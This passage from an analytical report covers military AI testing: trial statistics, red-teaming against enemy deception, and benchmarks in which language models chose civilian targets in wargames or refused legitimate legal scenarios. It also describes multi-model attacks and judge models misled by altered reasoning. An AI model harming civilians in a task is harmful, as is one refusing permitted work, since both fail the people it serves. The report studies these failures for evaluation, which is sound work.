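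Testers can still check whether a system helps the commander judge well. Callahan (2025, *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*) accepts that no simple accuracy score exists for proportionality. He suggests a test scenario with a strike near a school, to see whether the system offers a smaller munition or a different angle of attack. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops such benchmarks, so he has a stake in the idea, but the test is sensible. The test applies mainly to software that proposes plans. This includes language models, which also need their own tests.

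### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show the lorry system *n* civilian lorries and it makes no mistake. They cannot conclude that it never errs. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers conventionally want this chance to be no more than 5% before they rule out an error rate as high as *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for *n* gives

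*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a mistake, or 473 trials if the system makes one mistake. At this confidence level, a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a mistake, and each further tenfold reduction in the error rate requires about ten times as many trials.

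The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next. Military trials seldom meet this condition. A camera that films ten lorries for a few seconds each can produce 300 pictures, but if the software recognises a lorry in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next. In the worst case, the software gets either all the frames of a lorry right or all of them wrong, so the testers have in effect run only ten trials. Ten trials without error show only that the error rate is below about 26%.

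The trials must also match the operating conditions. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood argues that a weapon's reliability also depends on its user. A rifle jams more often if the soldier doesn't clean it, and the lorry system's errors will likewise depend partly on how well people maintain its sensors.

Testing each condition separately soon requires thousands of trials. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and lorries with or without camouflage make 72 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in each would take 21,528 trials without a mistake. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten conditions, even a run without mistakes would show only that the error rate in each is below about 10%. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls the range of scenarios for such weapons immense, if not infinite, and concludes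 that militaries may have to accept some risk of failure and concentrate on making systems fail harmlessly.

Testers can narrow the problem by choosing conditions with the mission and the law in mind. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) recommends test scenarios that include factors relevant to IHL. *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, provides realistic air, land and naval scenarios, each with legal questions. A catalogue of hard cases helps testers find faults, but it does not give an error rate for ordinary operations, where such cases are much rarer.

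### Why the same result means different things to two allies

Suppose the lorry system has passed a large, well-run trial, flagging 95% of military lorries and wrongly flagging 5% of civilian ones. Two allies receive this result. Ally A will use the system near the front, where half the lorries are military. Ally B will use it over a region behind the front, where one in 50 is military. Each ally's system scans 1,000 lorries.

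| | Ally A | Ally B |
|---|---|---|
| Military lorries present | 500 | 20 |
| Military lorries flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian lorries wrongly flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 28% |

The software is identical and makes errors at the same rate per lorry in both places. Ally B's list is far worse because the software sees many more civilian lorries there. If Ally B's drones struck everything they flagged, they would hit 49 civilian lorries and 19 military ones. If analysts checked each flag first, a list that is 28% correct might still be a useful starting point, provided they had time to reject most of it.

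For 95% of Ally B's flags to be correct, the system would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of civilian lorries to about 0.1% while still finding the same share of military ones. To show a rate below 0.1%, testers would need the 2,995 trials without error from the earlier calculation, all on civilian lorries of the kinds found in Ally B's region. Ally B could also make the software flag a lorry only when its score is very high, which would reduce false alarms but miss more military lorries.

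A test report should therefore give separate error rates for military and civilian lorries, and leave each ally to combine them with its own estimate of the traffic. A figure such as "95% of flags were right" depends on the proportion of military lorries on the test range as well as on the system's performance, so nobody can use it elsewhere. Even the separate rates may not hold in another region. If farmers in Ally B's region drive old army lorries, the software will mistake more than 5% of civilian lorries for military ones. In war, nobody knows the share of military traffic exactly, and the enemy can change it overnight.

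### Simulation

Simulators let testers run more trials and include scenes they could not safely stage, such as children running between lorries during an attack. Testers can also replay a scene and change a single detail, such as the height of the sun, to find out what caused a mistake.

A simulated trial is evidence about the real world only if the simulator resembles the real world in the ways that affect how the software performs. Three thousand runs against the same computer model of a lorry do not show how the software would handle three thousand different lorries. A simulator may also leave out things its programmers did not know about, such as mud covering markings in spring. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that simulators can fully reproduce a battlefield, especially one with civilians moving through it. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends using data from actual conditions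 wherever the risks are high, partly because commanders will have better reason to trust the result.

To validate a simulator, testers predict results with it and then run some of the same scenes with real lorries. They should write down the predictions beforehand and compare each condition separately, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose the simulator predicts mistakes in 2% of dusk scenes, and 50 real trials at dusk produce five mistakes. If the prediction were correct, the chance of five or more mistakes would be about 0.3%, so the testers should stop relying on the simulator for dusk, even if its noon predictions match the real trials. Where real trials are impossible, testers should report the simulated result as weaker evidence and not count it as a trial.

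Armies can gather some evidence by fielding a system gradually. The same paper quotes a proposal to treat such systems like medical residents, who get more unsupervised work as they prove themselves. For its first months, the lorry system might only suggest targets, while people check each suggestion and record the mistakes.

### Deception by the enemy

The calculations above do not cover deception, because an enemy does not choose conditions at random. A pattern of paint that fools the software might turn up by chance on one lorry in ten thousand, and ordinary trials would almost certainly miss it. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, it may paint every lorry in the column that way, which could raise the error rate from 0.01% to nearly 100% in a week.

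An enemy can disguise military lorries as civilian ones or leave decoys that draw attacks towards civilians. The ICRC says that people who use an autonomous weapon must understand how it reacts to such deception, just as a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb must know whether the enemy is jamming the signal. It regards an attack without that understanding as close to firing blind.

Callahan recommends red teams, groups whose job is to fool the system. A red team for the lorry drone would start with what an enemy can easily get, such as netting, paint, mud and false number plates, and then try attacks that need some knowledge of the software. Callahan also wants tests against thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as a convoy of identical pickups of a model that both civilians and irregular fighters drive.

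A red team should report which tricks worked, how much time and knowledge each one took, and whether the system gave any sign that something was wrong. A drone that stops and requests human help when it detects an odd shape is much safer than one that flags it as a target with 99% certainty. The report cannot show that no other trick exists. If a skilled team fails for three months, that shows only that deceiving the system is difficult for a team with those skills and that much time.

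### How much error is acceptable

People who accept all of these measurements still disagree about what result should count as a pass. Some compare the system with a trained soldier, some want a fixed limit, and some think setting any general number is a mistake.

Soldiers make these errors too. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. They list causes that a machine would not share, including lack of sleep, fear, and gunners' tendency to see the enemy when they expect to. They argue that if a system kills fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, banning it means preferring more deaths because people did the killing.

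This is a powerful argument if the comparison comes out that way, but Trabucco and Heller admit that no one has made it systematically. Their Gulf War figure is a share of losses, not the chance that a gunner misidentifies a target, and it is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles. A proper comparison would need roughly 2,300 trials each of the system and the soldiers to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one. The testers would also have to decide whether to test rested or exhausted soldiers, and whether to place them beside the road or in front of a screen. Wood adds that they should compare a soldier using the system with a soldier using ordinary weapons, because the software would not be sent to war without soldiers.

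A system that errs less often than soldiers can still harm more people by mistake if it makes more attacks. If soldiers err in one attack in 50 and make ten attacks a day, they will hit a wrong target about every five days. A system that errs half as often and makes 1,000 attacks a day will hit ten wrong targets daily. Its mistakes will also tend to repeat, because every copy of the software has the same fault.

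Supporters of fixed limits want a standard that a system can clearly fail. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues note that predictability is a matter of degree, so even a ban on "unpredictable" weapons must specify how much unpredictability is too much. They propose basing tolerance thresholds on the likelihood and severity of harm, taking into account the quality of the evidence. They compare this with a British rule for dangerous industries, under which operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" and regulators classify risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. A forum of governments and other interested groups would set the thresholds.

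NATO's targeting doctrine offers a narrow precedent because, according to Sari, it already sets in advance how accurately and how recently a sensor must have located a target. But Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs in a worldwide forum on acceptable risk. Another difficulty is that a 5% limit on false alarms would approve the same system for both allies in the table, although most of Ally B's flags are wrong. An army might also treat anything under the limit as permitted and stop looking for ways to do better.

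The argument against any general numerical threshold is based on how the law treats doubt. Sari compares how certain different states require an attacker to be. The United Kingdom requires a possible civilian to be treated as one only when the doubt is substantial. Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. Sari thinks the search for one threshold is misconceived, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause. Accuracy figures are still relevant, since a flag that is right 28% of the time, with nothing else to support it, would fail even Norway's test.

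Wood goes further and asks only whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. He imagines an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilian workers inside. A bomb would kill everyone, while a small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes brooms for rifles. Wood concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that a commander who has both may be obliged to choose the drone. A limit on the drone's error rate, wherever it was set, would not lead to that conclusion.

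Under the ICRC's reading of the law, by contrast, each strike by an autonomous weapon is a separate attack, so the drone that shoots a cleaner has attacked a civilian. Wood sees a single attack, on the headquarters, and treats the cleaner's death as incidental harm that the commander weighs beforehand. On Wood's reading, the misidentification rate therefore goes into the estimate of civilian harm, whereas on the ICRC's it counts against using the weapon there at all.

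Wood is right that no single figure can decide whether a weapon is lawful everywhere, but his test leaves the decision to the army that wants to use the weapon, and an ally cannot check whether it is "predictable enough" without measurements. Fixed limits suit the parts of a system that work much the same in every mission. Allies could agree, for example, that an abort command must fail less than once in a thousand times, with and without jamming. For recognition, they would do better to agree on how to measure errors by type of object and condition, and let each commander and legal reviewer apply the results to the place where the drone will fly. Comparing the system with soldiers is a useful further check if the soldiers have been tested too.

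## Testing decision-support tools, language models and their operators

Soldiers who approve a machine's suggestions need testing as much as the machine does. The damage from a faulty target list depends on how many entries are wrong and how many of those the soldiers catch. If 50 of 1,000 suggested targets are wrong and the soldiers catch four in five, ten wrong targets get through. If they catch one in five, 40 get through with the same software. A commander needs to know both the software's error rate and the soldiers' catch rate to take proper precautions.

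Few people may be available to check targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven with twenty people matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Checking 1,000 targets takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, and more than 40 eight-hour shifts at twenty minutes each. Early reports said Israeli officers spent only seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Even an officer with plenty of time can miss an error if the screen shows only a map pin and a confidence score.

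### Language models in a simulated air war

Language models can propose whole plans as well as targets. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project involving Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested how such models choose targets.

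Drinkall used three general-purpose models whose makers had Pentagon contracts: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model played all six invented nations in an air-war crisis. Every turn, each nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to missile strikes. Another program then summarised events and started the next turn, and the simulation ended after 14 turns. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten simulations set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

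Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five hit military targets such as an airbase, five hit "dual-use" sites such as a bridge or power station, and five hit civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets as breaches of distinction. He counted strikes on dual-use sites separately because they can be lawful if the site is a military objective at the time.

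His other two measures were the average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike and the deaths from the worst such strike in each run. Each type of target had a fixed death toll, averaged from three real attacks. These tolls ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
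| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 did worst on civilian strikes and expected deaths, but 30 runs were too few to distinguish GPT-4o from Gemini-2.5 on any measure. Results varied little by region, except that two models chose more dual-use strikes outside the South China Sea. Across all three models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of a single decision would miss that rise.

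A run allowed at most 252 actions, so LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target at least once in every 73 actions. That would be a terrible record for a staff officer, but the simulation differs from staff work in ways that could make the models look better or worse than they would be in use. Half of the listed actions were strikes, and the models could target a refugee camp every turn, so they may have chosen strikes they would not have proposed unprompted. The simulation also labelled targets, for example as "civilian hospital", which may have made civilian targets easier to avoid than they would be in real operations.

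The death tolls are also crude, because each type of target had a fixed number. A model got no credit for choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until a station was empty, so the measures do not test precautions. Strikes on military targets had no death toll, so an attack on a weapons factory in a crowded district counted as causing no deaths. Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models, and no officer reviewed the models' choices. The results therefore show that models given identical situations differ in how often they choose unlawful targets, but they do not predict how many civilians would die if an army used one of these models as an adviser.

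### Newer tests of legal knowledge and conduct

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for openly unlawful help, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and o3-mini refused over 98%.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US military's law-of-war, engagement and ethics rules. One question describes a valuable target whose destruction would kill 15 civilians, and the right answer only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Guessing would score about 33%. Some questions have nothing to do with IHL, including one about an ethics official's duty to answer queries on a general's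 financial disclosure.

GPT-4o refused nearly every openly unlawful request and answered nearly all the legal questions correctly, yet it chose a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's runs. The three experiments used different instructions and perhaps different versions of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive. A likely explanation is that a quiz question or a blatant request makes the legal issue obvious, whereas in a long crisis the model has to identify it unprompted. Armies should therefore treat a high score on legal questions as a minimum requirement and test the model's conduct separately.

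In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to the work of a military staff. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked the models to draft a plan as the commander on one side. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for lawful plans, and three language models used these to mark the answers.

Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 produced lawful recommendations 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three large models with openly available weights (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama-4-Maverick) scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop (Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

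Compression, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that it fits on a small computer, made the small models perform even worse. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cut Llama-3.2-3B's score from 31.0% to 7.5%. An army that tests the original model in a data centre and then gives troops a compressed copy has not tested the version they use.

Li and colleagues also removed or falsified parts of the intelligence. Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they deleted 40% of the sentences, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the facts with contradictory reports. The score covers target priorities, allocation of forces, timing and protection of the commander's own troops, so it does not show whether the plans became less lawful. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict. Having models write out their reasoning before deciding raised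 legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

The small differences between the best models mean little. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both test subjects and judges. On 27 scenarios that human experts also marked, individual judges agreed with the experts between 85% and 93% of the time, which is too low to rank models that are three or four points apart. Disproportionate force was also the most common violation, at 38% of the total, and competent lawyers are most likely to disagree with a checklist in that category. These problems are much less likely to account for the gap of more than 35 points between the large and small models.

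Refusal rates are also easy to misread. A refusal counted as a success in the test that used 322 unlawful requests, but as a failure in the test by Johns and colleagues, whose questions were legitimate. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, and had a lower compliance score on the rest. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the post-Soviet region. An ally comparing refusal rates needs to know what the testers asked the models to do.

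### Software that plans and acts in several steps

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational data and present options to commanders. An agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps. It chooses its own sources and tools, may remember earlier work, and can hand tasks to other agents. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In August, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing methods could support such a promise.

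Researchers collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that these practices depend on eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken.

Three of the assumptions are that testers can specify beforehand the system's possible behaviour, its inputs, and the other systems it connects to. Testers usually group similar cases and try one from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends where to move units. It might recommend transferring a repair unit between rear areas, or pulling away the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both are "reassignments", but a tester who tries only the first does not learn whether the agent would recommend the second. The agent also decides which sensors to consult, so testers do not fully control its inputs.

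Testers also make three assumptions about stability: that repeated trials sample the same behaviour, that the system's goal stays fixed, and that results remain valid until somebody changes the system. But an agent with a memory can change without a new software version. If such an agent tracks ships and passes its picture from one watch to the next, the incoming officer receives its guesses mixed with its observations and cannot tell them apart, while the system is still recorded as unchanged.

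Well-tested parts can behave unpredictably together, though testers also assume they won't. A planning agent might assign supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents, each of which returns a plan that is sound on its own but uses a different timetable. Attackers can also exploit combinations of models. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time on its own.

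The eighth assumption is that a human operator understands the system well enough, and has enough time, to stop it.

Richard and colleagues propose replacing the broad claim that an agent is safe with narrower claims that evidence can support. An army would approve an agent for one role under stated conditions. For a strike-planning agent, testers could then:

- examine every step as well as the final plan, since a plan may look sound even though the agent never checked for a nearby hospital;
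- write rules that block certain actions in the software itself, such as assigning an aircraft without authorisation;
- repeat the same mission many times from the same starting memory, to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies;
- plant errors in the messages between agents and trace how far they spread;
- attack the assembled system as well as each agent.

Language models can help grade the long records these tests produce, but testers must first check that the models grade reliably. Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge model's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

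The paper infers the weaknesses from how agents work, without testing a military agent, and many of the proposed methods have not yet been validated in command and control. Secret programmes may also have better methods. But the reasoning is hard to fault where allies connect their agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, each nation's agent reports in ordinary language to a coalition agent that combines the reports. When another nation joins, the combined system is untested, even if every national agent passed its own trials.

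### How readily people follow machine advice

Richard and colleagues call human supervision the largest gap and leave it to other researchers. Psychologists distinguish two ways supervision fails. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is rejecting advice that deserves trust. Both can cause deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner.

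*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot that had said it could make mistakes gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

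The experiment differed from military use in ways that matter: the participants were not soldiers, the task was a memory puzzle, and they could not look again for evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work.

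In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

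On average, the cadets switched their answers 6.5% of the time, against 11.6% for the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that military education and familiarity with AI help people judge when to trust a machine. They may be right, but the cadets also scored 77% in the practice round, against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. People who can do a task have less reason to take advice, and the raw switching rates are not adjusted for this.

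Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made little difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but here the description gave no indication of whether the advice was correct. An ally's certificate that covers different operating conditions could likewise make a wrong suggestion more persuasive to an officer.

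### Testing the operator and the software together

A joint test needs cases whose answers the testers know. For a team that approves targets, the testers could mix sound suggestions with wrong ones, such as an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier or a school that an old map shows as a barracks. The usual operators would then work through the list on their normal screens, at the pace planned for war and preferably at the end of a long shift. The testers should also run the same cases with the people alone and the software alone. If people do better alone than with the software, it is making their decisions worse, even if it scores well by itself.

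Kahn and colleagues provide a simple way to score the answers. An operator can follow right advice, reject wrong advice, follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Counting all four prevents a team from looking careful merely because it rejects a lot of advice.

The share of wrong suggestions should also be realistic. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. Operators who see a mistake every other minute in a trial will stay more alert than they would in service. But trials take longer when mistakes are rare. By the arithmetic used for the lorry system, a team must catch 29 wrong suggestions without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in ten. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, the trial needs about 580 suggestions.

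Testers can use the same trials to compare safeguards. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Committing to an answer first is not enough, because their own participants did so and still deferred to a robot that gave random advice. Explanations also need testing, because Richard and colleagues report that they can increase over-reliance, especially when they are hard to follow or merely make the advice sound plausible. Language models are very good at sounding plausible. Operators probably need a quick way to check the claim, such as seeing the original image and its date.

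Many rules on human judgement and control require a person to approve each attack, but signatures and approval rates are not enough to show whether that person exercised judgement. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. One team rejects exactly the 100 wrong ones. The other rejects every tenth suggestion without looking, and so approves about 90 wrong targets. Both teams approve 900 suggestions and sign for each one.

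Testers can tell a careful team from a careless one by subtracting the share of right suggestions the team rejects from the share of wrong ones it rejects. A careful team that rejects every wrong suggestion and no right ones scores 100 points, while a careless team that rejects 10% of both scores zero. Testers have to do this calculation in trials, because in service nobody knows straight away which suggestions were wrong. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, and they want armies to record each rejection and the reason for it.

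A trial result holds only for the workload tested. If a team catches nine errors in ten at 20 suggestions an hour, the trial does not show how many it would catch at 200. When an army approves a decision-support system, it should therefore specify the number of suggestions per operator per hour as an operating condition, alongside terrain and weather. A commander should need a new test before exceeding that rate.

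## Proposals for a common set of test practices

An ally could rely on such a workload limit only if it knew how the testers had arrived at it, but each military currently writes its own test rules. The fullest attempt to write common rules for several countries came from outside government. In December 2024, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a white paper with 22 practices for testing military AI.

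### How experts from rival states agreed

The experts worked for nearly two years in a "track 2" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between academics and former officials. They wanted to find out whether people from these countries could agree on specific practices, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Earlier meetings had brought together former officials, computer scientists, lawyers and business people, including some from Russia.

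DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes unofficial talks, apparently part of the same process, whose participants were finalising test guidelines in May 2024. In one exercise, they acted out a crisis between two invented countries. One side's weapon hit a plane and killed the other side's pilot, and the side that owned the weapon blamed the algorithm. A former senior US official said that nobody would believe this excuse unless that side had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. By this account, the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough. It may also explain why the white paper covers accident investigations as well as trials.

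The white paper does not bind any government. American participants in the May talks met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterwards, but these contacts gave the text no official standing. The experts only ask governments to consider which practices could go into a legally or politically binding instrument.

### What the 22 practices cover

The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, arranges the practices under design, deployment and international standards. By subject, they fall into eight groups:

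| Subject | Number | What the experts want |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | 5 | Plan tests from the start of development; choose methods that suit how well people can understand the system; test the whole assembly, including older equipment; use red teams to look for catastrophic errors; keep errors in generative AI within stated limits |
| Realism | 3 | Use data from conditions close to those of deployment; try harsh and rare cases; state how far simulation will replace real trials and how testers will validate it |
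| Legal compliance | 1 | Design tests so that reviewers can judge compliance with IHL |
| Human factors | 2 | Measure how well operators can supervise the system in operational conditions; get the results to commanders and civilian leaders |
| Changes in use | 4 | Keep testing until retirement and before each move to a new environment; look for new hazards; check that fielded systems still meet their goals; manage the data they collect |
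| Incidents | 1 | Consider standards for investigating serious incidents and fixing the cause |
| Transparency | 2 | Exchange lessons between governments; publish parts of the test methods |
| Wider rules | 4 | Draw on civilian standards; consider a role for the United Nations; consider binding rules; apply precaution |

The practices on realism address a common AI failure. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The white paper recommends using real data where possible. Because armies often cannot collect enough data on enemy equipment, it also allows them to add synthetic data if they track its origin and quality.

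Giving commanders test results affects how people use a system. The West Point cadets gave advice more weight when told only that its source was well tested. A commander can do more with a figure, such as one ambulance in five wrongly flagged. Helmer et al. (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, a report from a panel at that year's Seoul summit on military AI, also consider giving commanders the results key to decisions about risk.

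One practice comes close to setting a pass mark. Where an army builds generative AI into critical decision support or weapon control, testers must confirm that its errors stay within "negligible limits", which the army must specify. The best of the nine language models in *WARBENCH* recommended lawful plans 92% of the time. An 8% error rate is not negligible in any ordinary sense, so none of the nine would have been acceptable for advice on targets unless officers reliably caught the unlawful plans. But each state would choose its own limit, so an army could declare 8% negligible.

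#### Tests that lawyers can use

The practice on legal compliance would require lawyers to write down their questions before engineers design the trials, so that the tests can support a legal review. Reviewers usually receive whatever the testers happened to measure. For the drone that searches for army lorries, lawyers might ask for separate error rates for ambulances and ordinary lorries, the time an operator has to abort, and results at dusk if the army plans to fly then. Testers cannot work out the error rates or the dusk results afterwards if nobody recorded the type of lorry or the light during the trials.

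The text also refers to "the obligation to conduct legal reviews". China has that obligation under Additional Protocol I, but India and the United States have not joined the treaty. The American experts made a small concession by accepting the phrase. But the text covers only "relevant" legal requirements, so Washington could endorse this practice and still treat its own reviews as policy rather than a legal obligation.

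#### Publishing the methods

The experts want states to publish documentation standards, design policy and doctrine, legal review procedures, and their criteria for deciding how rigorously to test a component and how serious a possible accident would be. They do not ask for test results. For example, an army could announce that it requires 3,000 failure-free trials of any abort link without saying which drone passed or over what distance.

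Outsiders could then see whether a state's rules were strict, though not whether the state followed them. The practice applies only "where possible given national security considerations", and each state would decide for itself what to exclude.

#### Precaution until experience grows

The last practice is for states to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience developing, testing and fielding military AI. The experts define this as approaching a new product with "caution, pause, and review" when its effects are disputed or unknown. They do not say how much experience would be enough or who would judge it.

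States gain experience with military AI mainly by using it, so a ban that lasted until they had that experience would never end. Gradual fielding, in which people at first check every suggestion the system makes, is more practical but still hard to sustain in an arms race. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points to the security dilemma, in which one state's military investment makes others feel less safe and so less willing to spend time on testing. Rivals therefore have good reason to write the rule on fielding together, because a state that is cautious alone may fear falling behind.

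### Other proposals

In 2023 the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), a group of experts from several regions. Its report *Responsible by Design* (2025) recommends testing military AI as robustly as other safety-critical systems, and investing enough in tests that decision-makers can trust the AI as much as comparable equipment without it. That comparison gives testers a useful target for an air-defence gun, but is little help with a language model that drafts campaign plans, because there is no older machine to compare the model with.

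The commission is more exact about records, and wants audit trails that cover model settings, training data, software patches, outputs and the points where people intervened. It borrows part of its structure from the standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation, whose framework lists five activities that should continue throughout a system's life: legal and ethical evaluation, transfer of responsibility and knowledge, training, testing, and risk assessment.

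The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) has a more technical aim. Its authors came from arms manufacturers such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, from universities, and from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries. Defence ministries across the European Union approved the text, but it is presented only as "food for thought". It recommends a standard evaluation framework for general-purpose AI, a plan for standards, and requirements for test facilities. One annex defines testability as how well testers can set criteria for a model under its operating conditions and check whether it meets them. Another criticises developers for training and testing on only a few curated datasets, and proposes ten steps with review and testing after each phase. This is closer to a usable method than anything in the white paper, although manufacturers helped write the criteria that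 armies might use to judge their products.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the department's testers on systems still in development. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) of UNIDIR suggest starting from eight mechanisms that militaries already use and applying them to AI throughout its life.

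| Proposal | What it asks for | Of whom | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2024 (CNAS) | 22 practices, from test design to incident standards and published methods | Governments and their militaries | No inspector; governments would consider enforcement later |
| GC REAIM, 2025 | Testing as robust as for other safety-critical systems, audit trails, published national test standards | States, militaries and industry | National audits and incident reports |
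| European Defence Agency, 2025 | Standard evaluation methods, a standards plan, test facilities | EU defence ministries and industry | Reviews within each project; no outside check |
| US Department of Defense, 2025 | Sound test methods during development | The department's own testers and programmes | Inside the department |
| Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025 | Use of eight existing military mechanisms to govern AI | Armed forces | Through the armed forces' own procedures |

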